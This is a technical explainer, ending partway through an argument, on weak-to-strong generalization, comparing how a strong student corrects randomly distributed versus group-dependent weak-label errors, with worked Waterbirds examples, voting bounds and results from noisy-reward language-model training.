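# Random and Group-Dependent Errors in Weak Labels: Which Ones a Strong Student Corrects

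## Weak labels, strong students and two patterns of error

Weak-to-strong generalization is the tendency of a capable machine-learning model, trained on labels from a less capable source, to become more accurate than that source. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI named it in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They were concerned that people may one day have to supervise models whose work they cannot reliably check. The same question comes up in more ordinary settings, because true labels are expensive and doubtful ones are cheap. Anyone with a large stock of cheap labels has to decide whether a model can safely train on them. Two label sets with the same share of wrong labels can differ completely in where those errors fall, so the share alone is an incomplete guide.

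### The training setting

The *weak supervisor* is the less capable party that provides the training labels. It can be a small model, a person or a simple rule. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives the example of a rule that labels a document's sentiment as positive if the text contains "incredible", labels it as negative if the text contains "horrible", and otherwise gives no label. The *strong student* is the more capable model that trains on the supervisor's labels. It is usually pretrained, which means it has already learned from a large body of general data. A *weak label* is any label from the weak supervisor, right or wrong. Many papers call the supervisor a "teacher" and the weak label a "pseudolabel".

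Burns and colleagues fine-tune (train further) a small pretrained model, the supervisor, on true labels and have it label examples it has not seen. They then fine-tune a large pretrained model, the student, on these weak labels. Finally, they fine-tune the large model on true labels instead, and call its performance with this perfect supervision the strong ceiling. They score all three models against the truth. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would get a perfect score against the weak labels, even though it had not improved on the supervisor.

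The *weak-to-strong gain* is the student's accuracy minus its supervisor's on the same test set. In regression, where the answer is a quantity and not a class, it is the supervisor's excess risk minus the student's, excess risk being the expected error beyond that of the best possible predictor. The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) divides the gain by the distance between supervisor and ceiling:

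PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as it would have with true labels. PGR and the gain in accuracy can rank students differently. In one experiment, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, to supervise two stronger vision models. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a gain of 4.1 points and a PGR of about 58%. The other reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a larger gain of 7.6 points but a lower PGR of about 42%.

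Students often outperform their weak supervisors. One possible reason is that a pretrained student may already represent the task well, so the supervisor only has to indicate which skill to use rather than teach it. But the training objective rewards the student for predicting the supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones. Burns and colleagues, who make both points, expect that with unlimited data and no precautions the student would imitate the supervisor perfectly, giving a PGR of zero. They suggest that the outcome may depend heavily on the structure of the supervisor's errors and on how easily the student can imitate them.

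### Spurious features and the Waterbirds pictures

A *core feature* is the property that determines the true label. A *spurious feature* is a property that usually goes with the label but does not determine it. Researchers who study the difference often use Waterbirds, a set of pictures that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built for the purpose. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds, meaning seabirds and waterfowl, from all other birds, which count as landbirds. The bird is the core feature and the background is the spurious one. In the training pictures Sagawa and colleagues put 95% of each kind of bird on the matching background. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer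 Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, list the counts:

| | Training pictures | Test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,225 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,225 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |

The *majority group* consists of the examples where the spurious feature points to the true label (here the top two rows), and the *minority group* of those where it points to a wrong one (the bottom two). Some papers, such as *Just Train Twice* (2021), treat each row as a separate group, which gives two majority and two minority groups. The *minority share*, written η, is the fraction of examples in the minority group. It is 240 out of 4,795 in the training pictures, or 5.0%, and exactly half in the test pictures.

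A labeller that looked only at the background and ignored the bird would be right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training pictures (95.0%), but on only half of the test pictures, because the mix of pictures is different. It is therefore useful to distinguish three minority shares: η_ℓ in the labelled data from which the supervisor learned, η_u in the unlabelled data that the supervisor labels for the student, and η_t in the test data. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, treat η_ℓ and η_u as separate quantities because either data set can be unbalanced without the other. To account for the different η_t in their balanced test set, Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training data when they report an average.

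Average accuracy can hide poor accuracy on one group, so researchers also report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. On Waterbirds, this is the lowest accuracy among the four rows of the table. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on the true labels in the ordinary way, it reached 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. When they stopped training after a single pass through the data, it reached 93.8% on average and 6.7% on its worst group. If a model like the second were used as a weak supervisor, most people would accept its overall accuracy, but it would mislabel nearly all of one group.

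Spurious features occur in text as well as images. In MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, a model must decide whether the second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it, or does neither. According to LaBonte and colleagues, 76% of the training pairs with a negation word in the second sentence are contradictions, so a model can use a word like "never" to predict a contradiction instead of comparing the sentences.

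The Waterbirds reference labels themselves contain mistakes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that three species labelled as waterbirds are landbirds. With the labels corrected, the worst-group accuracy of group DRO, a standard method that trains against the loss on the worst-off group, is 94.1% instead of 90.6%. Differences of a few points in worst-group accuracy on this data set therefore deserve some suspicion.

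### Types of label error

The *flip rate* ρ is the probability that a weak label is wrong, either overall or at a given input. The usual types of label error differ in what ρ depends on.

In *symmetric label noise*, every label has the same probability ρ of being wrong, regardless of the input or the true class. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) defines it for c classes as keeping the true label with probability 1 − ρ and changing it to each of the other classes with probability ρ/(c − 1). With two classes, this is like tossing a biased coin for each example and swapping the label if it lands tails.

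*Class-conditional noise* lets the flip rate depend on the true class. For example, annotators might mistake 10% of waterbirds for landbirds but only 1% of landbirds for waterbirds. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) traces this kind of error to systematic confusion between similar classes, which is common when crowds of paid annotators label images. A table of probabilities with one row for each true class describes the noise completely, so every waterbird has the same chance of being mislabeled. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) notes that the symmetric and class-conditional models both ignore the properties of individual examples.

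The probability of an *instance-dependent error* depends on the input, so ρ becomes a function ρ(x). Medical diagnosis from images is the standard example, since a poor scan is easier to misread than a good one. With two classes there are two such functions, one for inputs whose true class is positive and one for those whose true class is negative. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* requires their sum to stay below 1 at every input. Otherwise the labels could agree with the truth on average but be uninformative or misleading for some inputs.

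A *group-dependent error* is an instance-dependent error concentrated on one group, here the minority group. Fairness research uses the term slightly differently. In *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, Wang, Liu and Levy (2020) let the error rate depend on the true class and on membership of a protected group, such as a race or gender. In one of their examples with two groups, all labels are correct except those of one group's true negatives, each of which has a 70% chance of being wrong. Within that class and group, errors occur at random. With spurious features, the groups instead depend on whether an example's label matches its background, and the examples may have no group labels. Burns and colleagues similarly describe the situation with their own weak models as a hard debiasing problem in which the bias is unknown.

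With one flip rate for the majority and one for the minority, the overall rate is a weighted average:

ρ = (1 − η) · ρ_majority + η · ρ_minority

Under this formula, if η is 5%, getting every minority example wrong adds only five percentage points to a supervisor's overall error.

### Noise or fixed mistakes

Lang and colleagues object to calling label errors "noise" when the supervisor is a model or a rule. In their setting the supervisor is a fixed function of the input, so it mislabels certain pictures every time, without any outside process corrupting the labels. Class-conditional noise therefore cannot describe its mistakes. Lang and colleagues argue that even instance-dependent noise is a doubtful description, because the flip rate at any single picture is either 0 or 1. Burns and colleagues do use "instance-dependent" for the errors of their weak models, though the two groups probably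 agree about the facts.

The objection has practical consequences. If errors come from fresh coin tosses, a second round of labelling mostly errs on different examples. At a flip rate of 5.4%, one would expect only about 29 pictures in 10,000 to get a wrong label both times, and with enough rounds a majority vote would remove nearly all the mistakes. A fixed function repeats every one of its mistakes, so asking it again is useless. Moreover, some rule produces those mistakes, and a student might in principle learn the rule. There are cases in between, such as a tired annotator, or a language model that samples its answers with some randomness. (For their chess experiments Burns and colleagues sampled at temperature 0, a setting that removes the randomness.)

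It still makes sense to speak of an error rate within a group if the labels are treated as fixed and the randomness comes from drawing an example. Lang and colleagues define the error rate for a subset of the inputs this way, as the probability that the supervisor mislabels an example drawn at random from the subset. A flip rate of 70% on the minority group then means that 70% of minority pictures carry a wrong label, whether the error was random or a model misread the picture.

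Fixed errors also need not follow a pattern in the inputs. A program could turn each picture's file name into a scrambled number, use the numbers to select 5.4% of the pictures, and swap their labels. It would select the same pictures on every run, but a student that saw only the pictures could not work out which labels the program had swapped. Judging a set of weak labels therefore requires considering both how the errors arise and how they are spread over the inputs.

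### Two labellers with the same accuracy

This made-up example uses 10,000 pictures like those in Waterbirds, 5,000 of each kind of bird. The background matches the bird in 9,500 pictures and does not in the other 500, so the minority share is 5%. We also assume that each kind of bird makes up half of every count below.

Labeller A flips labels at random at a rate of 5.4% in both groups, which on average gives 513 wrong labels in the majority group and 27 in the minority group. Labeller B uses some information about the birds but relies heavily on the background. It mislabels 2% of the majority group (190 pictures) and 70% of the minority group (350 pictures).

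| | Labeller A | Labeller B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, majority group (9,500) | 513 | 190 |
| Wrong labels, minority group (500) | 27 | 350 |
| Wrong labels in total | 540 | 540 |
| Overall accuracy | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| Accuracy on the minority group | 94.6% | 30.0% |

Overall accuracy does not distinguish labeller A from labeller B, and neither does the number of errors in each class, because both mislabel 270 landbirds and 270 waterbirds. A total of 540 errors could include any number of the 500 minority examples, from none to all. A third labeller that used only the background would mislabel all 500 minority examples and no others, and its accuracy would be 95.0%, slightly higher than that of A or B.

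## Estimating what random errors cost

Labeller A's 540 wrong labels are spread at random over the pictures, and such errors have little effect on a student trained on enough data. The amount of data needed depends on the flip rate, and a short calculation gives a usable estimate.

### Why random flips average out

Write the two classes as +1 and −1, and let y be the true label of an input. Under symmetric noise the weak label equals y with probability 1 − ρ and −y with probability ρ, so its mean is

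(1 − ρ) · y + ρ · (−y) = (1 − 2ρ) · y

Random flips at rate ρ multiply the mean label by 1 − 2ρ, which is 0.892 at labeller A's flip rate of 5.4% and 0.2 at a flip rate of 40%. When ρ is below 1/2, this factor is positive, so the mean weak label has the same sign as the true one. At 1/2 the labels carry no information, and above 1/2 the mean weak label has the opposite sign.

A student is usually trained on only one label per picture, so it never observes this mean directly. But if it gives similar pictures similar outputs, it must give roughly the same output for many pictures. The best single output for a set of pictures is the mean of their labels under squared error, or the share of each label in the set under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. In both cases the output is closer to the more common label, so training on similar examples works much like a vote.

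The errors have to be independent across examples, but they can be the same every time the examples are labelled. The file-name program repeats its mistakes, and they still average out because the student pools different pictures and the program mislabels only a few of them.

Suppose n similar examples have the same true label, and each weak label is wrong independently with probability ρ. Count a correct label as +1 and a wrong one as −1. The average count should be 1 − 2ρ, and the truth fails to win the vote only if the average falls to zero or below. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent, bounded quantities can stray from its mean. For quantities between −1 and +1, the chance of falling short by t or more is at most exp(−nt²/2). Setting t = 1 − 2ρ gives

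P(the truth fails to win) ≤ exp(−n(1 − 2ρ)²/2)

To keep this chance below some δ, it is enough to have n ≥ 2 ln(1/δ) / (1 − 2ρ)² similar examples. For a 1% chance of failure, the numbers are:

| Flip rate ρ | Shrinkage 1 − 2ρ | Similar examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5.4% | 0.892 | 12 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 26 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 58 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 231 |
| 45% | 0.1 | 922 |
| 49% | 0.02 | 23,026 |

Raising the flip rate from 5.4% to 30% adds a few dozen examples per vote, while raising it from 40% to 45% adds almost 700. The bound also overestimates how many examples are needed. An exact count shows that three are enough at 5.4%, with a 0.84% chance of failure, and roughly 130 at 40%.

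### Choosing between whole rules

A student does not hold a separate vote for each kind of picture. It picks one rule for all inputs, and the same arithmetic applies to that choice. A rule with true error rate e disagrees with symmetric weak labels at the rate

e · (1 − ρ) + (1 − e) · ρ = ρ + (1 − 2ρ) · e

As long as the flip rate ρ is below 1/2, the more accurate of two rules also fits the weak labels better on average, but the difference can be small. At a flip rate of 40%, a perfect rule disagrees with 40% of the weak labels, and a rule with a 5% error rate disagrees with 41%.

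The perfect rule and a rival differ only on the inputs that the rival gets wrong. If k training examples fall there, the rival fits the weak labels at least as well as the perfect rule only if at least half of those k labels are flipped. At a flip rate of ρ, this has probability at most exp(−k(1 − 2ρ)²/2). With N rivals, the chance that any of them fits as well is at most N times that bound. About k = 2 ln(N/δ) / (1 − 2ρ)² examples among the inputs each rival gets wrong are therefore enough to keep this chance to δ. This number grows only with the logarithm of N. With a million rivals and a 1% chance of failure, k is 47 at a flip rate of 5.4% and 922 at 40%.

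With more than two classes, random errors can outnumber correct labels and the true class can still be the most common label, because the errors are spread across the wrong classes. If the errors are split evenly among the K − 1 wrong classes, this holds as long as the error rate ρ is below (K − 1)/K, which is 90% for ten classes. In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) prove that certain deep networks reach the best possible accuracy under symmetric noise up to this threshold, with no special treatment of the noise. Their proof covers networks that would converge on the right class probabilities given unlimited data, and it does not establish how much data a real network needs.

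### Networks that can fit any labels

The counting argument fails when the student can fit any labels. With two classes, there are 2ⁿ ways to label n examples. If the student can produce all of them, ln N is about 0.69n, and the formula for k requires more examples than the data set contains, at any flip rate.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that ordinary image networks can fit random labels. They replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, with a random one. A small Inception network, trained without regularisation (measures that discourage overfitting), fitted 100% of the random training labels but got only 9.78% of the test pictures right, no better than guessing. Trained the same way on the true labels, the network also fitted 100% of them but got 85.75% of the test pictures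 right. On ImageNet, which has over a million pictures in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels.

Zhang and colleagues also randomised only part of the CIFAR-10 labels. The networks still fitted every training label, and their test error rose steadily towards 90% as the random share grew. So the networks memorised the wrong labels while still learning from the correct ones. This result is hard to reconcile with the usual view that a model generalises because it is too simple to fit noise. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) infers from the experiment that even the effective model class of deep networks is not simple, although they generalise well on natural data.

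In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) found a much more favourable result at very high flip rates. They kept a fixed set of correctly labelled pictures and added up to 100 random labels for every correct one. The flip rates below account for random labels that happen to be correct.

| Data set | Random labels per correct one | Flip rate | Test accuracy of best network |
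|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits, 10 classes) | 100 | 89.1% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 10 | 81.8% | 85% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 5 | 83.3% | 70% (true class among the top five guesses) |

On MNIST, the accuracy of a perceptron, the simplest network tested, dropped to about 40% at the highest noise level, so in this experiment the more capable student was less affected by bad labels.

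Zhang and Rolnick designed their experiments differently, which may explain why their results look contradictory. Zhang and colleagues reduced the number of correct labels when they raised the flip rate. Rolnick and colleagues kept the correct labels and enlarged the data set with randomly labeled examples. They report that losing correct labels does more harm than gaining wrong ones. They also reused each picture many times with conflicting labels, so no network could have fitted them all. When they drew new pictures for the random labels on MNIST instead, the results were essentially the same.

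Their figures for data set size agree well with the voting argument. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were 10 random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were 50. Counting the random labels, the total rose from about 22,000 to 510,000, a factor of about 23. The true class leads any other class by 1/11 of the labels in the first case and 1/51 in the second. If the number of labels must grow with the inverse square of that lead, as in the Hoeffding bound, the expected increase is a factor of about 21.5.

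Rolnick and colleagues suggest that the averaging happens within each batch during training. A network updates its weights after each batch of examples, in the direction that reduces the average loss on the batch. Random labels push the weights in directions that roughly cancel, while the slightly more common correct labels push in a consistent direction. Consistent with this, accuracy under noise improved as they raised the batch size from 32 to 256. When they simulated an infinite batch with a modified loss function, accuracy no longer fell as the noise rose. In that limit, noise shortens the step that the true labels would have produced but barely changes its direction, as the factor 1 − 2ρ does for the mean label.

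The order in which a network learns also helps. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a network for one pass through the data from each of 100 random initialisations. On real data, many examples were classified correctly in almost every run and others incorrectly in almost every run, whereas examples in random data differed much less in difficulty. Arpit and colleagues conclude that networks first learn simple patterns shared by many examples and memorise the exceptions later. They also found that regularisation such as dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, can hinder the fitting of noise without reducing accuracy on real data.

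### When averaging fails

Averaging needs enough similar examples, and small data sets may not have them. Rolnick and colleagues saw something like a threshold in the number of correct labels. Networks learned poorly below it, and extra data added little above it. The threshold rises with the flip rate, so a labelled set that is large enough at 10% can be far too small at 40%. The flip rate is usually an estimate, and near 50% a small error in it greatly changes the number of examples needed. Someone who believes the rate is 40% when it is 45% will collect a quarter of the examples that the bound calls for.

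Long training can also remove the benefit. In the extreme case, a student memorises every weak label and gives each new picture the label of the most similar training picture. Even if similar pictures always have the same true label, the student makes errors at the rate ρ because it copies a single weak label each time, so its weak-to-strong gain is zero. Deep networks that fit every weak label usually do better than this, as they did on CIFAR-10 with partly randomised labels, but their accuracy still suffers.

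Stopping training early is the obvious remedy for random errors, given what Arpit and colleagues found about the order of learning, but it can also prevent a student from learning correct labels that are exceptions. The Waterbirds network that Sagawa and colleagues stopped after one pass through the training data misclassified nearly all of its worst group, even though all its training labels were correct. A student stopped that early may have fit neither the random errors nor the minority group.

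Rare inputs are vulnerable to random errors even when the flip rate is the same everywhere. At a flip rate of 40%, the bound requires 231 examples. The Waterbirds training set has 1,057 waterbirds on water, but only 56 on land. A majority vote among those 56 labels would be tied or wrong about 8% of the time. But a student that recognises the bird whatever the background can pool all 1,113 waterbirds, which mostly removes the problem. Which examples count as similar depends on the features the student uses, so the relevant n can't be determined from the data set alone.

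### Nearly random labels that still teach

*Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) gives the strongest theoretical result in this area. It describes a setting where the supervisor's accuracy tends to 50% as the data grow, while the student's tends to 100%. The student does this even though it fits every weak label exactly, which seems to match the cause of failure just described.

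Both models are linear classifiers for two classes. The supervisor learns from n true labels and then labels m = nᵘ new examples, with u greater than 1. Each model uses minimum-norm interpolation, which picks the linear rule with the smallest coefficients among those that fit its training labels perfectly. The student has nᵖ features, many more than it has examples. Of these, nʳ "favoured" features vary much more than the rest and together account for a fraction n^(−q) of the total variance. One favoured feature determines the true label. The supervisor has a subset of the student's features, described by its own exponents q_w and r_w, and its favoured features stand out less from the rest.

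Whether the student succeeds depends on whether u is above the threshold

q_w + r_w − min(1 − r, p + 1 − 2(q + r))

Above it the student's error tends to 0, and below it to 1/2. For example, take p = 2, q = 1 and r = 0.2 for the student, and 1.8, 1.5 and 0.2 for the supervisor. The threshold is then 1.7 − 0.6 = 1.1. So the student fails with fewer than about n^1.1 weak labels and succeeds with more. (The theorem also requires u to be below q + r, here 1.2, and sets another upper limit that is not binding in this example.)

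The proof treats the student's score on a new example as λ times the feature that determines the label, plus independent noise of fixed size. The student's accuracy is then 1/2 + arctan(λ)/π, which is 53% for λ = 0.1 and 97% for λ = 10. The supervisor's labels correlate weakly with the true feature, and with enough labels the student learns a large coefficient on that feature. The supervisor's mistakes come from many other features that hardly vary in the student's representation. The student fits these mistakes by making small adjustments to a huge number of coefficients, which statisticians call *benign overfitting* because the adjustments add little to the student's score on new examples.

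The supervisor's errors come from a fixed linear rule that the student could copy exactly, so they are not independent of one another. Wu and Sahai chose this setting because they regard independent label noise as a trivial case. Their result therefore goes beyond the voting argument, but only under strict assumptions: Gaussian features, a true label that depends on a single favoured feature, and a particular relation between the two models' features. The result also describes the limit of large n. In their simulations with n = 50, the student's accuracy rose gradually with m and did not jump.

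Wu and Sahai expect the outcome to change if the supervisor relies on a feature that the student's representation favours to an intermediate degree. Given enough weak labels, the student would then learn to imitate the supervisor. They have not proved this, but the prediction is worrying for pictures where the background is nearly as prominent as the bird.

### Random flips when training language models

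Most recent experiments with random flips on language models flip rewards rather than labels. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to a problem, a checker scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The checker might run a program against tests or compare a number with a reference answer. It corresponds to the weak supervisor, and a wrong score corresponds to a wrong label.

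Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three tests each. The model wrote a group of 16 programs for each problem, and the experimenters inverted all the group's test results together with probability p. Training compares each program with its group's average, so an inversion reverses the sign of every comparison. The expected training signal is therefore 1 − 2p times the clean one, by the same calculation as for labels. Each score below is a run's best result on 90 held-out problems with correct tests, averaged over several runs. The model scored 0.487 before training.

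| Flip rate p | Best score | Change from clean training, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.900 | |
| 10% | 0.894 | −0.6 (−2.6 to +1.4) |
| 20% | 0.896 | −0.4 (−2.0 to +1.2) |
| 30% | 0.880 | −2.1 (−3.7 to −0.4) |
| 40% | 0.817 | −8.3 (−13.7 to −3.0) |
| 50% | 0.599 | −30.1 (−48.1 to −12.2) |

The loss is small up to 30% flips and then grows quickly, like the number of examples in the voting table. The model still improved at 50%, where the test results carry no information. One reason is that Plesner and colleagues left a penalty for badly formatted answers unflipped, so the model could still learn the format. In a smaller trial on graduate-level science questions, with one run per setting, the best score was 0.600 with clean rewards and 0.603 with 30% flips.

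The loss in score depended on how the flips were grouped as well as on the flip rate. In the runs that Plesner and colleagues used to compare types of noise, inverting whole groups at a 10% flip rate gave a best score of 0.891. Flipping each program's results separately gave 0.864, and flipping each test result separately gave 0.854, though these two figures rest on only two runs each. A plausible reason for the gap is that separate flips change the ranking of programs within a group, and the method then rescales the damaged comparisons.

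Other work also finds that models can learn from noisy rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) trains a model with rewards that are wrongly given to 10% of wrong answers and wrongly withheld from 20% of right ones. These errors multiply the gap in expected reward between right and wrong answers by 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7, the counterpart of 1 − 2ρ for unequal flip rates. Correcting for the known rates brought results close to those of clean training when the model had eight attempts per problem, and improved on training without correction, which shows that the uncorrected flips had hurt performance.

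Zhu and Kang (2026) are much more pessimistic in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, where they found no safe level of noise. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems, accuracy was 1.5% lower than with clean data if 10% of the reference answers were wrong, and 9.8% lower if all of them were. When the reference answers were random integers between 1 and 1,000, the model ended up 6.7% to 27.8% less accurate than before training, depending on the benchmark.

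Zhu and Kang also dispute the claim by Shao and colleagues in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that training on entirely wrong answers works nearly as well as training on right ones. They rechecked that data set and removed 16.4% of it, mostly because answers marked as wrong were correct. That seems a fair objection to the claim about entirely wrong data, but it applies less to random flips at moderate rates, where most of the signal is correct by design.

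The results of the two 2026 experiments are closer than their titles suggest. At 10% noise, Zhu and Kang's loss of 1.5% lies within Plesner and colleagues' interval for the same noise level, although the tasks, scores and kinds of error differ. Plesner and colleagues drew new flips each time a problem came up, so the model's repeated attempts at that problem could average them out. In Zhu and Kang's main experiments, each problem kept the same wrong answer throughout, taken from the untrained model itself. The model could produce such answers easily, and it received 149% more reward on the wrong data than on the clean data. The small losses in the table above are therefore not a reliable guide to training on a stored set of doubtful answers, especially answers from a related model.

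## Checking whether correct labels outnumber wrong ones nearby

The voting argument assumed one flip rate for every input. Labeller B flips 2% of labels in the majority group and 70% in the minority group, so a vote among nearby labels is nearly always right in the majority group and nearly always wrong in the minority group.

### When the flip rate varies with the input

Write ρ(x) for the flip rate at an input x, and p(x) for the probability that x belongs to the positive class. For a clear picture of a bird p(x) is 0 or 1, while for a blurred one it may lie in between. If ρ(x) is the same for both classes, the weak label is positive with probability

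(1 − ρ(x)) · p(x) + ρ(x) · (1 − p(x)) = 1/2 + (1 − 2ρ(x)) · (p(x) − 1/2)

The most accurate classifier predicts the positive class wherever that class has a probability above 1/2. The most accurate classifier for the weak labels therefore matches the one for the true labels wherever ρ(x) is below 1/2 and gives the opposite answer wherever ρ(x) is above 1/2.

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves that the best classifier for the weak labels is also the best for the true labels if the flip rate ρ(x) is below 1/2 at every input, however the errors are otherwise distributed. It also proves that if a student's error rate against the weak labels is one percentage point above the lowest possible, its error rate against the true labels is at most 1/(1 − 2ρ_max) points above the lowest possible, where ρ_max is the highest flip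 rate at any input. This factor is 5 if ρ_max is 40% and 50 if it is 49%. A second bound depends less on ρ_max when inputs with high flip rates are rare.

The result assumes that the student can represent any rule, and it may fail for a more limited student. It also covers only plain accuracy. Suppose a clinic wants to flag every scan with more than a 30% chance of showing disease. If one kind of healthy scan has a flip rate of 35%, then 35% of its weak labels are positive, and a student that fits those labels well will flag every scan of that kind, even though the flip rate is below 1/2.

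Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) show in *Label Noise* that, when there are more than two classes and every input has one definite true class, the best classifier for the weak labels agrees with the best classifier for the true labels exactly when the true class is the most common weak label for every input.

When the supervisor is a fixed model or rule, the flip rate is 1 at every picture it mislabels, so the condition fails at those pictures. The classifier that best fits the weak labels is then the supervisor itself. The condition is more useful when applied to sets of pictures that the student treats alike, where the local flip rate is the share of wrong labels in the set.

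### How much error weak labels make unavoidable

Zhu and colleagues measure how much information about the true class remains in the weak labels at each input, and call this the relative signal strength. With two classes whose labels flip at the same rate ρ(x), it equals 1 − 2ρ(x), the shrinkage factor from the voting argument, when ρ(x) is below 1/2, and zero otherwise.

Suppose a fraction ε of the inputs have no signal. With two classes, no training method using only the weak labels can guarantee an error rate less than ε/2 above the best possible, however many labels it has. Random guessing on those inputs would achieve ε/2. Ordinary training with no correction for the noise gets within about ε of the best possible error rate, given enough data and a student that can represent the best classifier for the weak labels. For labeller B, ε is 5%. The limit applies to guarantees made without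 further assumptions, so a pretrained student that happens to favour the right features could still do better.

The overall share of wrong labels is a poor guide to ε. In the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N, which consists of CIFAR-10 pictures labelled by people, 40.21% of the labels are wrong. Zhu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on these labels, using features from DINOv2, an image model pretrained without labels. It classified 95.71% of the test pictures correctly. From comparing classifiers trained on the true and the weak labels, they conjecture that inputs with no signal make up at most 4% of the data. If so, this label set, with 40% errors, misleads a student on a slightly smaller part of the data than labeller B's set, with 5.4% errors.

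### A local majority vote on labeller B's labels

If a student distinguishes all four combinations of bird and background and gives every picture the most common weak label in its combination, it corrects all of labeller B's errors in the majority combinations, where 2% of the pictures are mislabelled. But 175 of the 250 landbirds on water have the label "waterbird", so the student calls all 250 waterbirds. It also calls all the waterbirds on land landbirds, because most of them have the label "landbird".

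| | Labeller B | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the majority group (9,500) | 98% | 100% |
| Accuracy on the minority group (500) | 30% | 0% |
| Overall accuracy | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Overall accuracy if half the test pictures are minority examples | 64% | 50% |

The student corrects 190 wrong labels in the majority group but mispredicts the 150 minority-group examples that were labelled correctly. Its overall accuracy rises by 0.4 points, so the average alone would suggest a weak-to-strong gain. The student makes the same predictions as the labeller that used only the background, even though the student can distinguish landbirds on water from waterbirds on water.

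With a minority share of η_t in the test data, this student's average gain is

(1 − η_t) · ρ_majority − η_t · (1 − ρ_minority)

For labeller B, the gain is positive only if η_t is below 6.25%. A test set with the same mix as the training data would show a small improvement, but a balanced one would show a loss of 14 points.

Averaging nearby labels removes random errors in the majority group, but it lowers accuracy in the minority group, where most labels are wrong, and more data lowers it further. If each label is wrong independently with probability 70%, a single label is right 30% of the time, a majority of five is right about 16% of the time, and a majority of 25 is right less than 2% of the time. A student that memorised its training labels and copied the label of the most similar picture would keep the supervisor's 30%.

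There is some evidence that real networks behave as if they held votes. Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018), in *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN*, compared image networks with the nearest-neighbour method, which gives an example the most common label among the training examples most similar to it. They found that a network's class probabilities tend to resemble the mix of labels among nearby training examples. When they changed 20% of the labels in MNIST at random, a network still reached about 100% accuracy. When they changed the same share by giving whole clusters of similar digits the same wrong label, accuracy dropped to about 80%, a loss roughly equal to the share of wrong labels. They give the example of an annotator who sorts cats from dogs and marks every poodle as a cat.

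This only partly supports the local-majority explanation. Every label in the altered clusters was wrong, so the experiment did not test a local flip rate of 70%. Drory and colleagues also inferred the link to nearest neighbours indirectly, from how the networks' outputs changed under different kinds of noise.

*The Rich Get Richer* (2021) describes a similar effect in semi-supervised learning, where a model trained on a few true labels helps to label the rest of its training data. Groups on which the model starts out accurate get better labels, and its accuracy on them improves further. On groups where it starts out inaccurate, training can make the model assign the same wrong class to slightly altered copies of an example, and accuracy falls.

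### How correctly labelled neighbours can fix an error

Lang and colleagues explain how a student can correct a supervisor whose mistakes are fixed. They divide the data into sets in which every example has the same true label, such as all landbirds, and assume that the supervisor mislabels fewer than half of the examples in each set. Their argument uses these definitions:

- The *neighbourhood* of an input contains the inputs similar to it, for example paraphrases of a text or pictures within some distance in a model's representation.
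- A student is *robust* at an input if it gives all the neighbours the same label as the input. A more general version of the theory requires this only for most neighbours.
- *Expansion* measures how well the correctly labelled examples connect to the wrongly labelled ones. Take a large enough part U of the correctly labelled examples. The set has expansion c if the share of wrongly labelled examples with a neighbour in U is always more than c times U's share of the correctly labelled examples. This has to hold only for parts that some possible student would classify correctly and robustly.

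If c is 0.8 and U contains 90% of the correctly labelled examples, for instance, then more than 72% of the wrongly labelled examples have a neighbour in U. The argument for correction then goes as follows:

1. The student fits the weak labels well, so it is right on most of the examples that the supervisor labelled correctly.
2. Because of expansion, many of the wrongly labelled examples are neighbours of these.
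3. A robust student gives the neighbours the same label. Since all examples in the set have the same true label, the student is now right where the supervisor was wrong.
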